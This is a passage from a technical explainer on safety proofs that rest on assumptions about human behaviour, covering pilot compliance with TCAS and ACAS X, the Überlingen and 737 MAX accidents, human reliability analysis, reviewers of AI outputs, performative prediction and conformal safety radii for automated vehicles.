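These experiments measure the defender's average result against the people who took part. A safety proof needs a limit that also holds for people who choose differently. The participants also had to pick one of the gates and could not bribe a guard or climb the fence, so the experiments do not test attacks outside the model, like those on WPA2.

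### Attackers who learn

In a single game, attackers cannot learn from their results. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues had online workers play poachers in five rounds over several weeks. Nine rangers protected a park of 25 cells, and about 38 people played each round. The rangers had no data in the first round, so they used the worst-case plan. After that, each behavioural model generated the next round's plan from the earlier attacks.

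The subjective-utility model failed as soon as it was fitted to the first round. It implied that guards attracted poachers, so the best plan would have been to guard the same nine cells all the time and never guard the other 16. Kar and colleagues repaired the model by allowing for people misjudging probabilities. They found that people overestimated high probabilities and underestimated low and medium ones, roughly the opposite of what prospect theory, a leading account of decisions under risk, predicts. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* also contradicts prospect theory on how people weigh probabilities.

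Even with this repair, the existing behavioural models all did significantly worse than the worst-case plan in the second round. In one layout of the park, the repaired subjective-utility model scored −5.26 and the worst-case plan −0.18. Kar and colleagues explain that the poachers had seen only a narrow range of guarding frequencies, so more data of the same kind would not have helped. In another layout, the repaired model outscored the worst-case plan from the third round on, but it took all five rounds to make up its early losses, and the other existing models never made up theirs.

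The poachers learned from their results. About 75 per cent of those who succeeded attacked a similar cell in the next round, compared with 52 per cent of those who failed. Kar and colleagues built this into a model called SHARP, which also relies less on its data in the early rounds. SHARP did better than all the other plans from the second round on, although in the layout above its second-round score of −0.10 was only slightly better than the worst-case plan's. *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016), an extended version of the study, also reports better results for SHARP against wildlife security experts in an Indonesian national park.

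When attackers learned, the worst-case plan therefore had the advantage until researchers modelled that learning. As with the car and the pedestrian, the worst-case limit holds however the other side adapts. In the two-gate example, the defender loses an average of 1.67 points per attack whatever the attackers have learned.

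## Operators whose correct response is part of the proof

Some systems are safe only if a person does the right thing at the right moment. A warning system can tell a pilot to climb, but it cannot make the aircraft climb. A worst-case model of the pilot is useless because it includes a pilot who ignores every warning, and no warning system is safe with such a pilot. The proof has to assume a correct response, and someone then has to measure how often pilots respond that way.

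### What an advisory is

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) as a last defence when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. Between 15 and 35 seconds before a predicted collision, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, which consists of a spoken command such as "climb, climb" and a range of vertical speeds on a display. The pilot flies the manoeuvre by hand. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate over a data link to direct one aircraft up and the other down.

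The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to succeed TCAS. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that ACAS X looks up the situation in a large table and picks the advisory with the lowest expected penalty. Engineers compute the table from a behavioural model in which the other aircraft accelerates at random and the pilot has the same chance of starting to respond at each time step. If that chance were 20 per cent a second, the average delay would be five seconds, but about 11 per cent of pilots would still not have responded after ten. Engineers assign a large penalty to near-collisions and a small one to each advisory, because needless alerts distract pilots and may teach them to distrust the system.

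### What the ACAS X proof covers

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, left the probabilities out and used a set of possible responses. For each advisory, they derived the positions and speeds from which following it prevents a near mid-air collision, meaning that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. They proved with KeYmaera X that no such event occurs if every advisory meets this condition, given three assumptions:

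- **Delay.** The pilot starts to comply within 5 seconds, or within 3 seconds if the advisory strengthens an earlier one.
- **Strength.** The pilot then accelerates vertically at g/4 or more (g/3 for a strengthened advisory) until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed. Here g is the acceleration due to gravity.
- **The other aircraft.** It flies in a straight line, and neither its horizontal nor its vertical speed changes.

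The theorem holds for any delay and strength that designers put into the formulas. These particular values come from the ACAS X specification.

The model allows the pilot to accelerate in the wrong direction before the deadline, typically at up to g/2, and to climb faster than advised after it. The set of behaviours B therefore includes hesitation but excludes never complying.

Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, 25 seconds before it meets another aircraft at the same height.

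| Pilot's response | Change in height after 25 seconds |
|---|---|
| Climbs after 5 seconds, as assumed | +460 ft |
| Climbs after 10 seconds | +340 ft |
| Climbs after 10 seconds, at half the advised rate | +180 ft |
| Descends after 5 seconds at 1,500 feet per minute | −460 ft |

If the other aircraft stays level, even the late, weak climb keeps the two aircraft more than 100 feet apart. If the other aircraft follows its own advisory to descend, a pilot who descends at the same rate will collide with it.

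The theorem describes safe advisories, but ACAS X may also issue unsafe ones. Jeannin and colleagues therefore checked the advisories in a development version of the table, which covered 648 billion situations. The check took about eight days on a cluster of ten computers and found about 15 billion cases in which the advisory was not safe by itself although a safe one existed. The developers regarded many of these as false alarms, because ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later. Jeannin and colleagues then proved a second theorem for advisories that a later one can still correct. Between 32 million and 899 million cases did not meet its conditions.

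With a five-second delay, the number rose from 32 million to 899 million as the pilot model allowed more freedom to accelerate before complying and to exceed the advised response. The check assumed perfect sensors and did not cover the situations between the table's entries.

One failure in the first test shows how obeying an advisory can create danger. An aircraft was climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards another that was 600 feet above it and descending. Without an advisory, they would have passed more than 500 feet apart vertically. The table's advisory was "do not climb", and a pilot who obeyed at once would have levelled off almost exactly at the other aircraft's height, unless a later advisory prevented it. The ACAS X team independently found the same behaviour in simulation and began correcting it.

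The assumption of straight flight is easier to relax than the assumption of compliance. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) models the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft may manoeuvre within limits. The limits are necessary because nobody can guarantee escape from an aircraft that is strictly more manoeuvrable. The theorems show that there is always a manoeuvre that avoids the collision. They allow the other pilot more freedom than the earlier theorem did, but they require the pilot who receives the advisory to choose such a manoeuvre, whereas the earlier theorem covered every manoeuvre that complied with a safe advisory.

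*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) presents a way to transfer proofs between versions of a model. In its ACAS X example, the original theorem's assumptions about the pilot carry over.

### How pilots actually respond

TCAS likewise assumes that the pilot will respond to a first climb advisory within 5 seconds and then climb at 1,500 feet per minute. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, compared this assumption with eight months of radar data from the Boston area.

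| Response to a climb advisory | Share |
|---|---|
| As TCAS assumes | 13% |
| Right direction, but too weak or too late | 63% |
| Opposite direction | 24% |

European results are little better. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 advisories from nine million flight hours for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. Their summary of the work, *What's Going On Up There?*, classed only 38 per cent as followed. According to *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, IFATCA's reminder to pilots and air traffic controllers, pilots responded to 34 per cent by flying in the opposite direction.

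Part of this shortfall comes from the test. A pilot in level flight who waits the permitted 5 seconds and then accelerates at g/4 needs another 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute, and so narrowly fails a test at 8 seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski added a second method that allows for this. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, although pilots still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly. But FlightGlobal reported that compliance with climb and descend advisories never exceeded 30 per cent, however long they lasted.

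In a survey of 3,800 pilots, EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed* found that crews did not follow 15 per cent of advisories, mainly because they could see the other aircraft. Many of the Boston advisories also arose where pilots had accepted responsibility for keeping clear of traffic by sight. The radar figures may therefore exaggerate how often pilots would ignore an advisory when a collision was about to happen. However, Michalski and Drozdowski found that vertical separation tended to improve when pilots followed an advisory correctly and to worsen when they did not.

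A safety case depends on how likely the operator is to respond wrongly in encounters that would end in a collision without a correct response, and these may differ from ordinary encounters. In *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss warn that simulations can underestimate collision risk if their pilots respond the same way whatever the encounter looks like.

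A few wrong responses can remove much of the benefit. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 62 if both aircraft have it and respond, and by about 8 if only one has it. Suppose that a crew does not respond in one encounter in ten, and that the risk in those encounters is the same as if only one aircraft had TCAS. The remaining risk is 0.9/62 + 0.1/8, or 2.7 per cent of the original, so the factor falls from 62 to 37. This calculation is optimistic, because a crew that flies in the direction opposite to the TCAS instruction can do worse than one without TCAS.

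Manufacturers can also make the assumption more accurate by changing what the crew has to do. Airbus describes one function that reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace and another that helps crews fly the rest.

### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a DHL cargo jet and a Russian passenger jet were on a collision course at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in Germany. Forty-three seconds before impact, the air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Before the controller had finished speaking, the Russian crew received a TCAS instruction to climb and the DHL crew received one to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people aboard died.

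TCAS can reverse its advisories when an encounter is getting worse. Kuchar and Drumm explain that it didn't in this collision because the Russian aircraft's unit, which was responsible for ordering a reversal, predicted the aircraft's path as if the crew would follow the climb advisory. The predicted separation therefore looked adequate until the last few seconds. The DHL unit would probably not have prevented the collision either, because the rules forbade a reversal while the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other vertically.

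Here the system had measurements showing that its assumption was false, but the prediction did not use them. EUROCONTROL proposed that TCAS should check whether an aircraft is moving as advised and, if it isn't, predict from its actual vertical speed. It also proposed dropping the 100-foot rule. Together, the two changes would have produced a reversal at Überlingen. EUROCONTROL estimated that similar failures to reverse occurred more than fifty times a year in European airspace and might cause a collision once every four years.

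The Russian crew's descent would have violated the assumption that the pilot complies in a proof for their own aircraft, and the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight in a proof for the DHL aircraft, whose crew did comply. A guarantee for either crew therefore depended on how the other crew behaved.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX depended on its pilots to recover from a software failure. An automatic function called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor on each plane activated MCAS repeatedly. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

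The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed the original safety assessment. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four of Boeing's assumptions about pilots:

1. They would readily recognise an unwanted input and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way.
2. This would not need exceptional skill or strength.
3. They would act immediately to reduce the force they had to apply to the controls.
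4. They would follow the emergency procedures they had learned by heart.

These assumptions agreed with FAA guidance, and Boeing relied on them when it classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The class sets the safety requirements for the equipment, so an optimistic assumption about pilots can also weaken the requirements on the system they may have to correct.

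In a simulator, Boeing tested how pilots responded when the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS controlled, moved as MCAS would move it. Boeing did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause this movement. On the accident flights, the same fault also made the airspeed and altitude readings disagree and set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several simultaneous alerts on pilots' responses.

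The tests measured the probability that pilots respond correctly when the stabiliser moves, but the safety case depended on the probability that they do so when a failed sensor causes the movement. The sensor failure made a correct response both necessary and harder. Responses also varied between crews. On the flight before the first accident, a different crew faced the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the automatic stabiliser control and landed.

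The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop validated ways to test assumptions about pilots. It also noted that a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry had found that no method existed for evaluating the probability of human error with a particular system design.

### Human reliability analysis

Nuclear power stations have used numerical estimates of human error for decades. In *human reliability analysis*, an analyst breaks an operator's task into steps and assigns each an error probability. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook introduced many analysts to THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. In THERP, the analyst takes a basic probability for each step from the handbook's tables, adjusts it for conditions such as stress and poor instructions, and allows for *dependence*, the tendency of one error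 to make another more likely.

Suppose an operator forgets to open a valve once in 100 attempts, and a colleague who checks the work would miss the mistake once in 10 if the two errors were independent. Both would then fail once in 1,000 attempts. But the colleague may trust the operator or read the same confusing label. If p is the checker's independent error probability, THERP replaces it with a larger one:

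| Dependence | Checker's error probability | With p = 0.1 | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | p | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 14.5% | 1 in 690 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 23% | 1 in 440 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 55% | 1 in 180 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

At high dependence, even a checker with p = 0 would miss half of the operator's mistakes, so more training for the checker helps less than giving the checker a separate source of information.

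The analyst has to judge the conditions and the level of dependence, and analysts disagree. Kirwan and colleagues (1997) asked 30 British assessors to estimate error probabilities whose true values were known, using three methods, including THERP. About 72 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value. In the later US HRA Empirical Study, several teams of analysts assessed the same simulator scenarios, and their results differed substantially even between teams that used the same method.

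These estimates are accurate enough to find the weakest step in a procedure, but they are poor support for a precise guarantee. If an estimate of 1 in 1,000 may be wrong by a factor of ten, a cautious proof has to use 1 in 100, and more than a quarter of the British estimates were off by more than that factor.

### Operators in a formal model

Formal verification can also cover the operator's mistakes without assigning them probabilities. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012) describe an operator's task as a sequence of actions, then use a program to generate variants in which the operator skips, repeats or replaces an action. A model checker then searches every state the operator and machine can reach together for accidents. This can show that the machine stays safe after any single mistake of those kinds, which is stronger and more useful than proving it safe only when the operator makes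 no mistakes.

A ten-step procedure has 10 variants that skip one step and 45 that skip two, and its steps can occur in 3.6 million different orders. Analysts therefore usually limit the number of mistakes they consider, and the proof does not cover an operator who exceeds that limit.

Misunderstandings are harder to include in the model than slips. The Russian crew at Überlingen competently carried out an instruction from someone with authority to give it, without skipping a step or pressing the wrong button. A designer can add to the model a controller who gives contrary orders, but only after realising that this could happen.

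### People who check the output of AI systems

A human reviewer often has the same role as the pilot when an AI system drafts a diagnosis, a contract or a program. A safety case based on human approval of every output depends on the assumption that the reviewer will notice the dangerous ones.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all been trained to use AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors averaged 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for those who received correct advice. Training and the freedom to disagree did not cancel the effect of bad advice, although the score doesn't measure what share of the errors the doctors caught.

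In an experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labelling images. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct each error they reported. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who viewed it favourably.

THERP's table suggests why a second reviewer may add little. Both reviewers see the same fluent answer before they form their own view, so what misleads one may well mislead the other. A reviewer who works out an answer before seeing this one, or checks this one against a different source, is more independent but takes longer.

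Designers can measure a reviewer's reliability by planting known errors among the outputs. The reviewer would have to catch about 300 planted errors in a row to support a miss rate below 1 in 100 with 95 per cent confidence. The result would apply only to errors like the planted ones, and a reviewer who expects a test may be more careful than one who has approved correct answers all week.

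## When the system's actions change the behaviour it predicted

Reviewers may become less careful when a system is usually right. Similarly, if automated cars begin to leave pedestrians more room, some pedestrians may walk closer to the traffic, and recordings from before the change will be a poor guide to where they walk.

D(P) is the probability distribution of other people's behaviour while the system follows policy P. When designers replace P with a new policy P′, the change from D(P) to D(P′) is called a *policy-induced shift*. The designers want a safety guarantee that holds under D(P′), but their recordings come from D(P). They can only record behaviour from D(P′) by deploying P′, which they don't want to do before they know it is safe.

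A worst-case limit on agents' behaviour can cover both the system's old policy and its new one, but probabilities estimated from recordings made under the old policy, and simulators built from those recordings, may be accurate only for the old policy.

### Why a simulator can be right about only one policy

Suppose engineers compare a simulator with real driving under policy P and find that its accident probability is within one in a billion of the true one. They then switch to policy P′, which has a one in 100 million chance of doing something odd that confuses other drivers and causes a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the simulator may not model how drivers react to this action, because P never performed it. The simulator would still be excellent for P, but it would understate the risk of P′ by about ten times the measured error.

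"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" concludes that after changing a single line of planning code, engineers would have to start road testing again from zero, because the people in old recordings cannot react to a new way of driving. At the paper's safety target, that means another 30 billion miles. The paper considers sensing much easier to test, because engineers can replay a recorded street to a new vision system.

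The conclusion about a single line of code is too strong for some changes. If engineers can prove that P′ acts like P except in certain situations, then trips that never reach those situations unfold as before, and the accident rate per trip can rise by no more than the share of trips that do reach them. This bound is useful for small repairs to rarely used code, but not for a new driving style, which affects nearly every trip. It also assumes that people don't learn about the change from one trip to the next.

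### Forecasts that come true after publication

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would cause activity that changed the outcome (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). Traffic predictions can fail the same way when an app predicts that a road will be quiet and drivers switch to it, making it busy.

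In 1954, Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, showed that a published forecast can come true even when people react to it. Let p be the forecast and R(p) the outcome after it is published, both between 0 and 1. The forecast comes true if R(p) = p. Since R(0) is at least 0 and R(1) is at most 1, the difference R(p) − p is zero or above at p = 0 and zero or below at p = 1. If R is continuous (has no sudden jumps), the difference must be zero for some p.

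For example, suppose a strong forecast makes some of a candidate's supporters stay at home, so that if the forecast share of the vote is p, the actual share is 0.7 − 0.4p. A forecast of 60 per cent then produces a share of 46 per cent, but a forecast of 50 per cent produces a share of 50 per cent and is correct.

The proof depends on continuity, and *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) mentions critics who think that social reactions rarely have this property. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that forecasters can do without it if they randomise. In one example, an event happens slightly more often than forecast when the forecast is 50 per cent or lower, and slightly less often when it is higher:

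$$R(p)=\begin{cases}p+0.01 & \text{if } p\le 0.5\\ p-0.01 & \text{if } p>0.5.\end{cases}$$

No single forecast comes true, but if the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between 50 per cent and a figure very slightly above it, the average forecast matches the average outcome. Perdomo proves that an efficient algorithm can find such forecasts from data whenever outcomes are bounded, even if people react abruptly to the forecast. With n observations, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

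These forecasts are correct on average, but they can also be the least informative ones available. In the example, they have the highest average squared error of any forecast:

| Forecast | How often the event happens | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01 |
| Random choice near 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

In the table, forecasts of 0 per cent and 100 per cent are equally accurate, but if the event is an accident, one leads to 99 times as many accidents as the other. Training a system only to predict well does not favour the safer forecast.

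### Retraining until the predictions settle

When a model goes out of date, engineers usually retrain it on newer data. If the model itself caused the change in behaviour, the retrained version may cause another. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows when this cycle ends. The title is the paper's term for predictions that influence what they predict.

One goal is a *stable* model, which would not change if it were retrained on the data that results from its use. Another is an *optimal* model, which has the lowest average loss of any model when each model's loss is measured on the data that would result from using it. The loss is a score for how bad a prediction is, such as its squared error.

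Let θ stand for the model's parameters. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here ε limits how far the distribution of data can move when θ changes by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that observations from one must move to turn it into the other. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as θ or the data change. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. When the condition holds, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

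Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the condition with an outcome of 1 + εθ, where θ is the prediction. For example, θ could be the number of people a car predicts will step out in every 100 passes. The car drives more slowly when θ is higher, which leads more people to step out. Engineers start with a prediction of zero and replace it after each round with the number they observed.

| Round | Prediction if ε = 0.5 | Prediction if ε = 1.5 |
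|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 8.13 |
| Eventually | 2 | grows without limit |

With ε = 0.5, the prediction settles at 1/(1 − ε) = 2. With ε = 1.5, each correction causes a larger change than the last. In practice the growth would stop at 100 on the tenth round, because no more than 100 people can step out in 100 passes. The prediction would then be stable and exactly right, but someone would step out on every pass, so the car would never get past anyone.

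A stable prediction can also be dangerous. Suppose a car drives fast because it predicts that nobody will step out, and its speed frightens everyone into staying on the pavement. The data confirm the prediction, so retraining doesn't change it, but the car could not stop in time if a child ran out. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank charges a customer a high interest rate because it expects a default, which makes the default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it.

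If people react only weakly, stable and optimal models are close together, and Perdomo and colleagues give an upper bound on the distance that is proportional to ε. In general, the two can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) therefore minimises the loss directly, allowing for the shift, and identifies conditions that make this tractable.

Designers who minimise the loss directly can lower it in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning fits people's present behaviour, and steering moves people towards behaviour that gives a lower loss. A car that slows down early so that pedestrians wait calmly is steering them, and so is one that frightens them off the road. The loss determines which of these behaviours counts as success, so designers who want safety have to include harm in the loss as well as prediction error. Even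 then, minimising the loss makes it low on average, whereas a safety proof needs a limit on how often harm occurs.

### Carrying a safety radius from one policy to the next

Conformal prediction can supply such a limit if the next encounter comes from the same source as the calibration data. A planner that uses the resulting circle can violate this condition, because the circle's radius affects how the car drives, and the car's driving affects how the pedestrian moves. The pedestrian's movement then determines how large the radius needed to be.

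Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal with this circle of dependence by changing the policy in rounds:

1. Start with a radius r that is large enough to be safe, and compute the car's plan from it.
2. Drive this plan many times and record how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths. Let q be the radius that these recordings support.
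3. Calculate how much further pedestrians could stray if the plan changed.
4. Choose a new radius r′ that covers both q and this extra distance, compute a new plan from it, and go back to step 2.

The third step combines two limits. One is the furthest a pedestrian's path can move per unit of change in the car's controls, and the other is the most the controls can change per metre of change in the radius. Their product, k, is the furthest a pedestrian's path can move for each metre of change in the radius. The new radius must therefore satisfy

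$$r'\ \ge\ q+k\,|r'-r|.$$

The new radius appears on both sides because a bigger change needs a bigger margin. If q is no larger than r, the smallest radius that satisfies the condition is

$$r'=\frac{q+kr}{1+k}.$$

Suppose the car starts with r = 2 metres, the recordings support q = 0.8 metres, and k = 0.25. The new radius is (0.8 + 0.5)/1.25 = 1.04 metres. This is 0.96 metres smaller, so pedestrians may move by up to 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.24 metres in response. The new radius covers this exactly, since 0.8 + 0.24 = 1.04. If later recordings also give q = 0.8, the next two radii are 0.85 and 0.81 metres. The radius shrinks gradually, and each step is small enough for the margin to cover people's reaction to it.

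If q is larger than r, the radius has to grow to (q − kr)/(1 − k). With r = 1, q = 1.3 and the same k, the new radius is 1.4 metres. This formula requires k to be below 1, because otherwise each extra metre of radius could provoke at least a metre of extra movement.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues aimed to cover 90 per cent of encounters, with 95 per cent confidence in each round's calibration. With 1,000 recordings, this means using the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st, which the usual conformal rule would use. If calibration failures were independent, the chance that all of 20 rounds met their target could still be as low as 36 per cent. Designers can get 95 per cent confidence in all 20 rounds together by going only slightly higher, to the 955th smallest error.

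The radius provably settles if k is below 1/3, there is a radius at which it could settle, and the number of recordings per round grows. Apart from sampling error, each round multiplies the distance to the settled radius by at most 2k/(1 − k), which is two-thirds for k = 0.25 and reaches 1 at k = 1/3. The safety guarantee does not depend on the radius settling, because each round has its own margin.

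The main test used a simulated pedestrian who walked at a steady pace and moved away from the car when it came near. By design, the predictor did not account for the car's influence on the pedestrian. With the margin, the radius shrank to about 0.78 and coverage met the 90 per cent target. A fixed radius of about 0.54, calibrated once, covered almost none of the pedestrian's paths. Recalibrating every round without the margin also gave coverage near zero at first, but coverage recovered once the radius stopped changing.

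These figures show how badly a conformal guarantee can fail when people react, but low coverage does not necessarily mean a high collision rate. The simulated pedestrian left the circle by moving away from the car. A pedestrian who stepped towards the car, for example to make it brake, would be more dangerous.

A second test, with one simulated quadcopter among five others, provides less evidence about the margin. The radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre and the aircraft made better progress, but every method that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tried avoided all collisions. They explain that the other aircraft had learned to avoid collisions during training and hardly changed their behaviour. The test also used k = 0.6, outside the range covered by the convergence proof.

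### Recalibrating without a margin

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, address the same problem, which they call endogenous distribution shift, without enlarging the radius to cover people's next reaction. They calibrate the radius, drive with it, recalibrate on the resulting data, and repeat until the radius has almost stopped changing. To avoid sudden jumps, they set each new radius to a weighted average of the old one and the latest estimate.

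They tested this on simulated vehicles crossing one another's paths. Only one vehicle used safety regions in the two-vehicle test, while all three did in the three-vehicle test. In the table, a miss means that a vehicle was outside its predicted region.

| Method | Misses, two vehicles (target 15%) | Collisions, two vehicles | Misses, three vehicles (target 10%) | Collisions, three vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
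| No safety regions | – | 43% | – | 35.2% |
| Calibrate once | 0.3% | 0% | 40.4% | 2.3% |
| Recalibrate in rounds | 12.4% | 0.5% | 11.0% | 1.0% |
| Recalibrate and retrain the predictor | 4.1% | 1.5% | 7.1% | 0% |

Calibrating once was far too cautious with two vehicles, where it caused some deadlocks, and far too optimistic with three. Designers therefore cannot assume that a shift will always cause errors in the same direction. The small differences in collision rates mean little, because with two vehicles 1.5 per cent is three collisions in 200 test runs.

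Binny and Dixit guarantee safety only once the process has settled, and earlier rounds can be much worse. With three vehicles, the version that retrained its predictor missed 71 per cent of positions in its first round, and 5.8 per cent of the runs ended in a collision. This is acceptable in a simulator, but on a public road it would put the people who encountered the car in the first round at risk. That risk is the main reason to prefer a method with a margin.

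A process that seems to have settled may also start changing again. With three vehicles, Binny and Dixit stopped after four rounds, but when they continued without retraining the predictor, the regions began to oscillate. Their proof of convergence requires the product of two bounds to be below 1. The first is on how much the vehicles' paths change when the radius changes, and the second is on how much the calibrated radius changes when the paths change.

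### Do people react in proportion?

Both conformal methods assume that a small change in the car's driving causes a correspondingly small change in behaviour, but many decisions depend on a threshold. Suppose a pedestrian crosses if the next car is at least four seconds away. The pedestrian will cross if the car is 4.05 seconds away but stay on the kerb if it is 3.95 seconds away. This difference of a tenth of a second changes the pedestrian's later position by perhaps three metres, and a hundredth of a second could do the same, so no finite value of k works.

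Thresholds can also prevent predictions from settling. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 for ever. Institutions often use thresholds, and Perdomo mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed cut-off.

A crowd can react smoothly even if its members do not. If people's thresholds are spread evenly between three and five seconds, a difference of a tenth of a second changes the decisions of only 5 per cent of them, and the average movement is 15 centimetres. This crowd can satisfy the condition of Perdomo and colleagues, which concerns the distribution as a whole, but it does not satisfy the condition of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, which limits how each person reacts when their intentions stay the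 same.

The calibrated radius can jump even when the crowd's behaviour changes smoothly. Suppose people who wait stay within 0.5 metres of their predicted position, while people who cross end up 3 metres from theirs. If the share who cross rises from 9 to 11 per cent, the radius needed to cover 90 per cent of people jumps from 0.5 to 3 metres. This violates Binny and Dixit's assumption about how the radius changes.

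Designers could instead count the people who change their minds as extra failures. If a circle covers 90 per cent of people and at most 5 per cent change their decision, it still covers at least 85 per cent, however far those people move. This approach needs no value of k, but an extra 5 per cent is too many failures for a safety case that allows only one in a million.

The car's plan can also change abruptly. A planner that routes the car in front of a pedestrian may switch to routing it behind when the radius grows by a centimetre. The formula for r′ assumes this does not happen. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues offer a slower alternative that computes the new plan for each candidate radius and measures how much it differs from the old one. This removes the need for the assumption about the planner, though the method still relies on the one about people.

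Panic is a more extreme reaction. Someone who might bolt in any direction at 4 m/s could, after one second, be up to 8 metres from where they would otherwise have been. Their top speed limits this distance, but the limit does not shrink when the change in policy is small. A margin wide enough to cover panic would lose most of the advantage over a worst-case model.

Even without panic, a limit on people's reactions can be hard to use. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive their limit by tracking how a small difference grows at each time step, so the limit increases exponentially with the length of the plan. If each step enlarged the difference by 10 per cent, 50 steps would multiply it by 117. They suggest estimating the limit from data instead, by trying several radii and recording the steepest reaction. This estimate will miss a panic that none of the tested plans provoked. Their simulation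 could not show this weakness, because the pedestrian's push away from the car varied smoothly with distance.

The method also needs a safe initial radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest one large enough to be valid for any policy the car might use, which is effectively a worst-case model. In a narrow street, a radius that large may leave the car no route. The car could collect data while parked, but only about how people behave around a parked car.

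People also learn from one encounter to the next, as the poachers in the online security games did. Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model produces the same distribution whenever it is deployed. The conformal methods rely on a similar assumption when they use one round's recordings to justify the next round's radius. Under that assumption, behaviour stops changing once the policy stops changing. But pedestrians might take months to discover that a car always gives way, and then become steadily bolder while its policy stays the same.

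This is a particular problem for a margin of k|r′ − r|, because the margin falls to zero when the radius settles. Suppose the radius has settled at 0.8 metres and pedestrians then grow bolder, so that covering 90 per cent of them would take 1.1 metres. The next calibration should detect the change, but until then the car has no margin for it. Designers could add an allowance d for the drift they expect between calibrations, which changes the formula for a shrinking radius to

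$$r'=\frac{q+kr+d}{1+k}.$$

With d = 0.1, the new radius in the first example would be 1.12 metres instead of 1.04. To choose d, designers would need to observe the same people over months of contact with an unchanged policy. More frequent calibration would let them use a smaller allowance.

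## How people adapt to safety systems and automated vehicles

Nobody can calculate from first principles how fast people will adapt to a new driving policy, so designers have to rely on observation. The longest record of such observations is for safety features in ordinary cars. Economists have argued since the 1970s that people respond to safer cars by taking more risks, a response called *risk compensation*.

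### Do people drive worse in safer cars?

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and several other car safety features compulsory (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) found signs that drivers had taken more risks since then. In a 2016 interview with Chicago Booth Review, *Sam Peltzman thinks you should belt*, he said he had compared the actual death rate with an estimate of the rate without the rules, and found no benefit. On this account, the features protected people in crashes but also led to more crashes, and extra deaths among pedestrians and others outside the car cancelled out the lives saved inside it.

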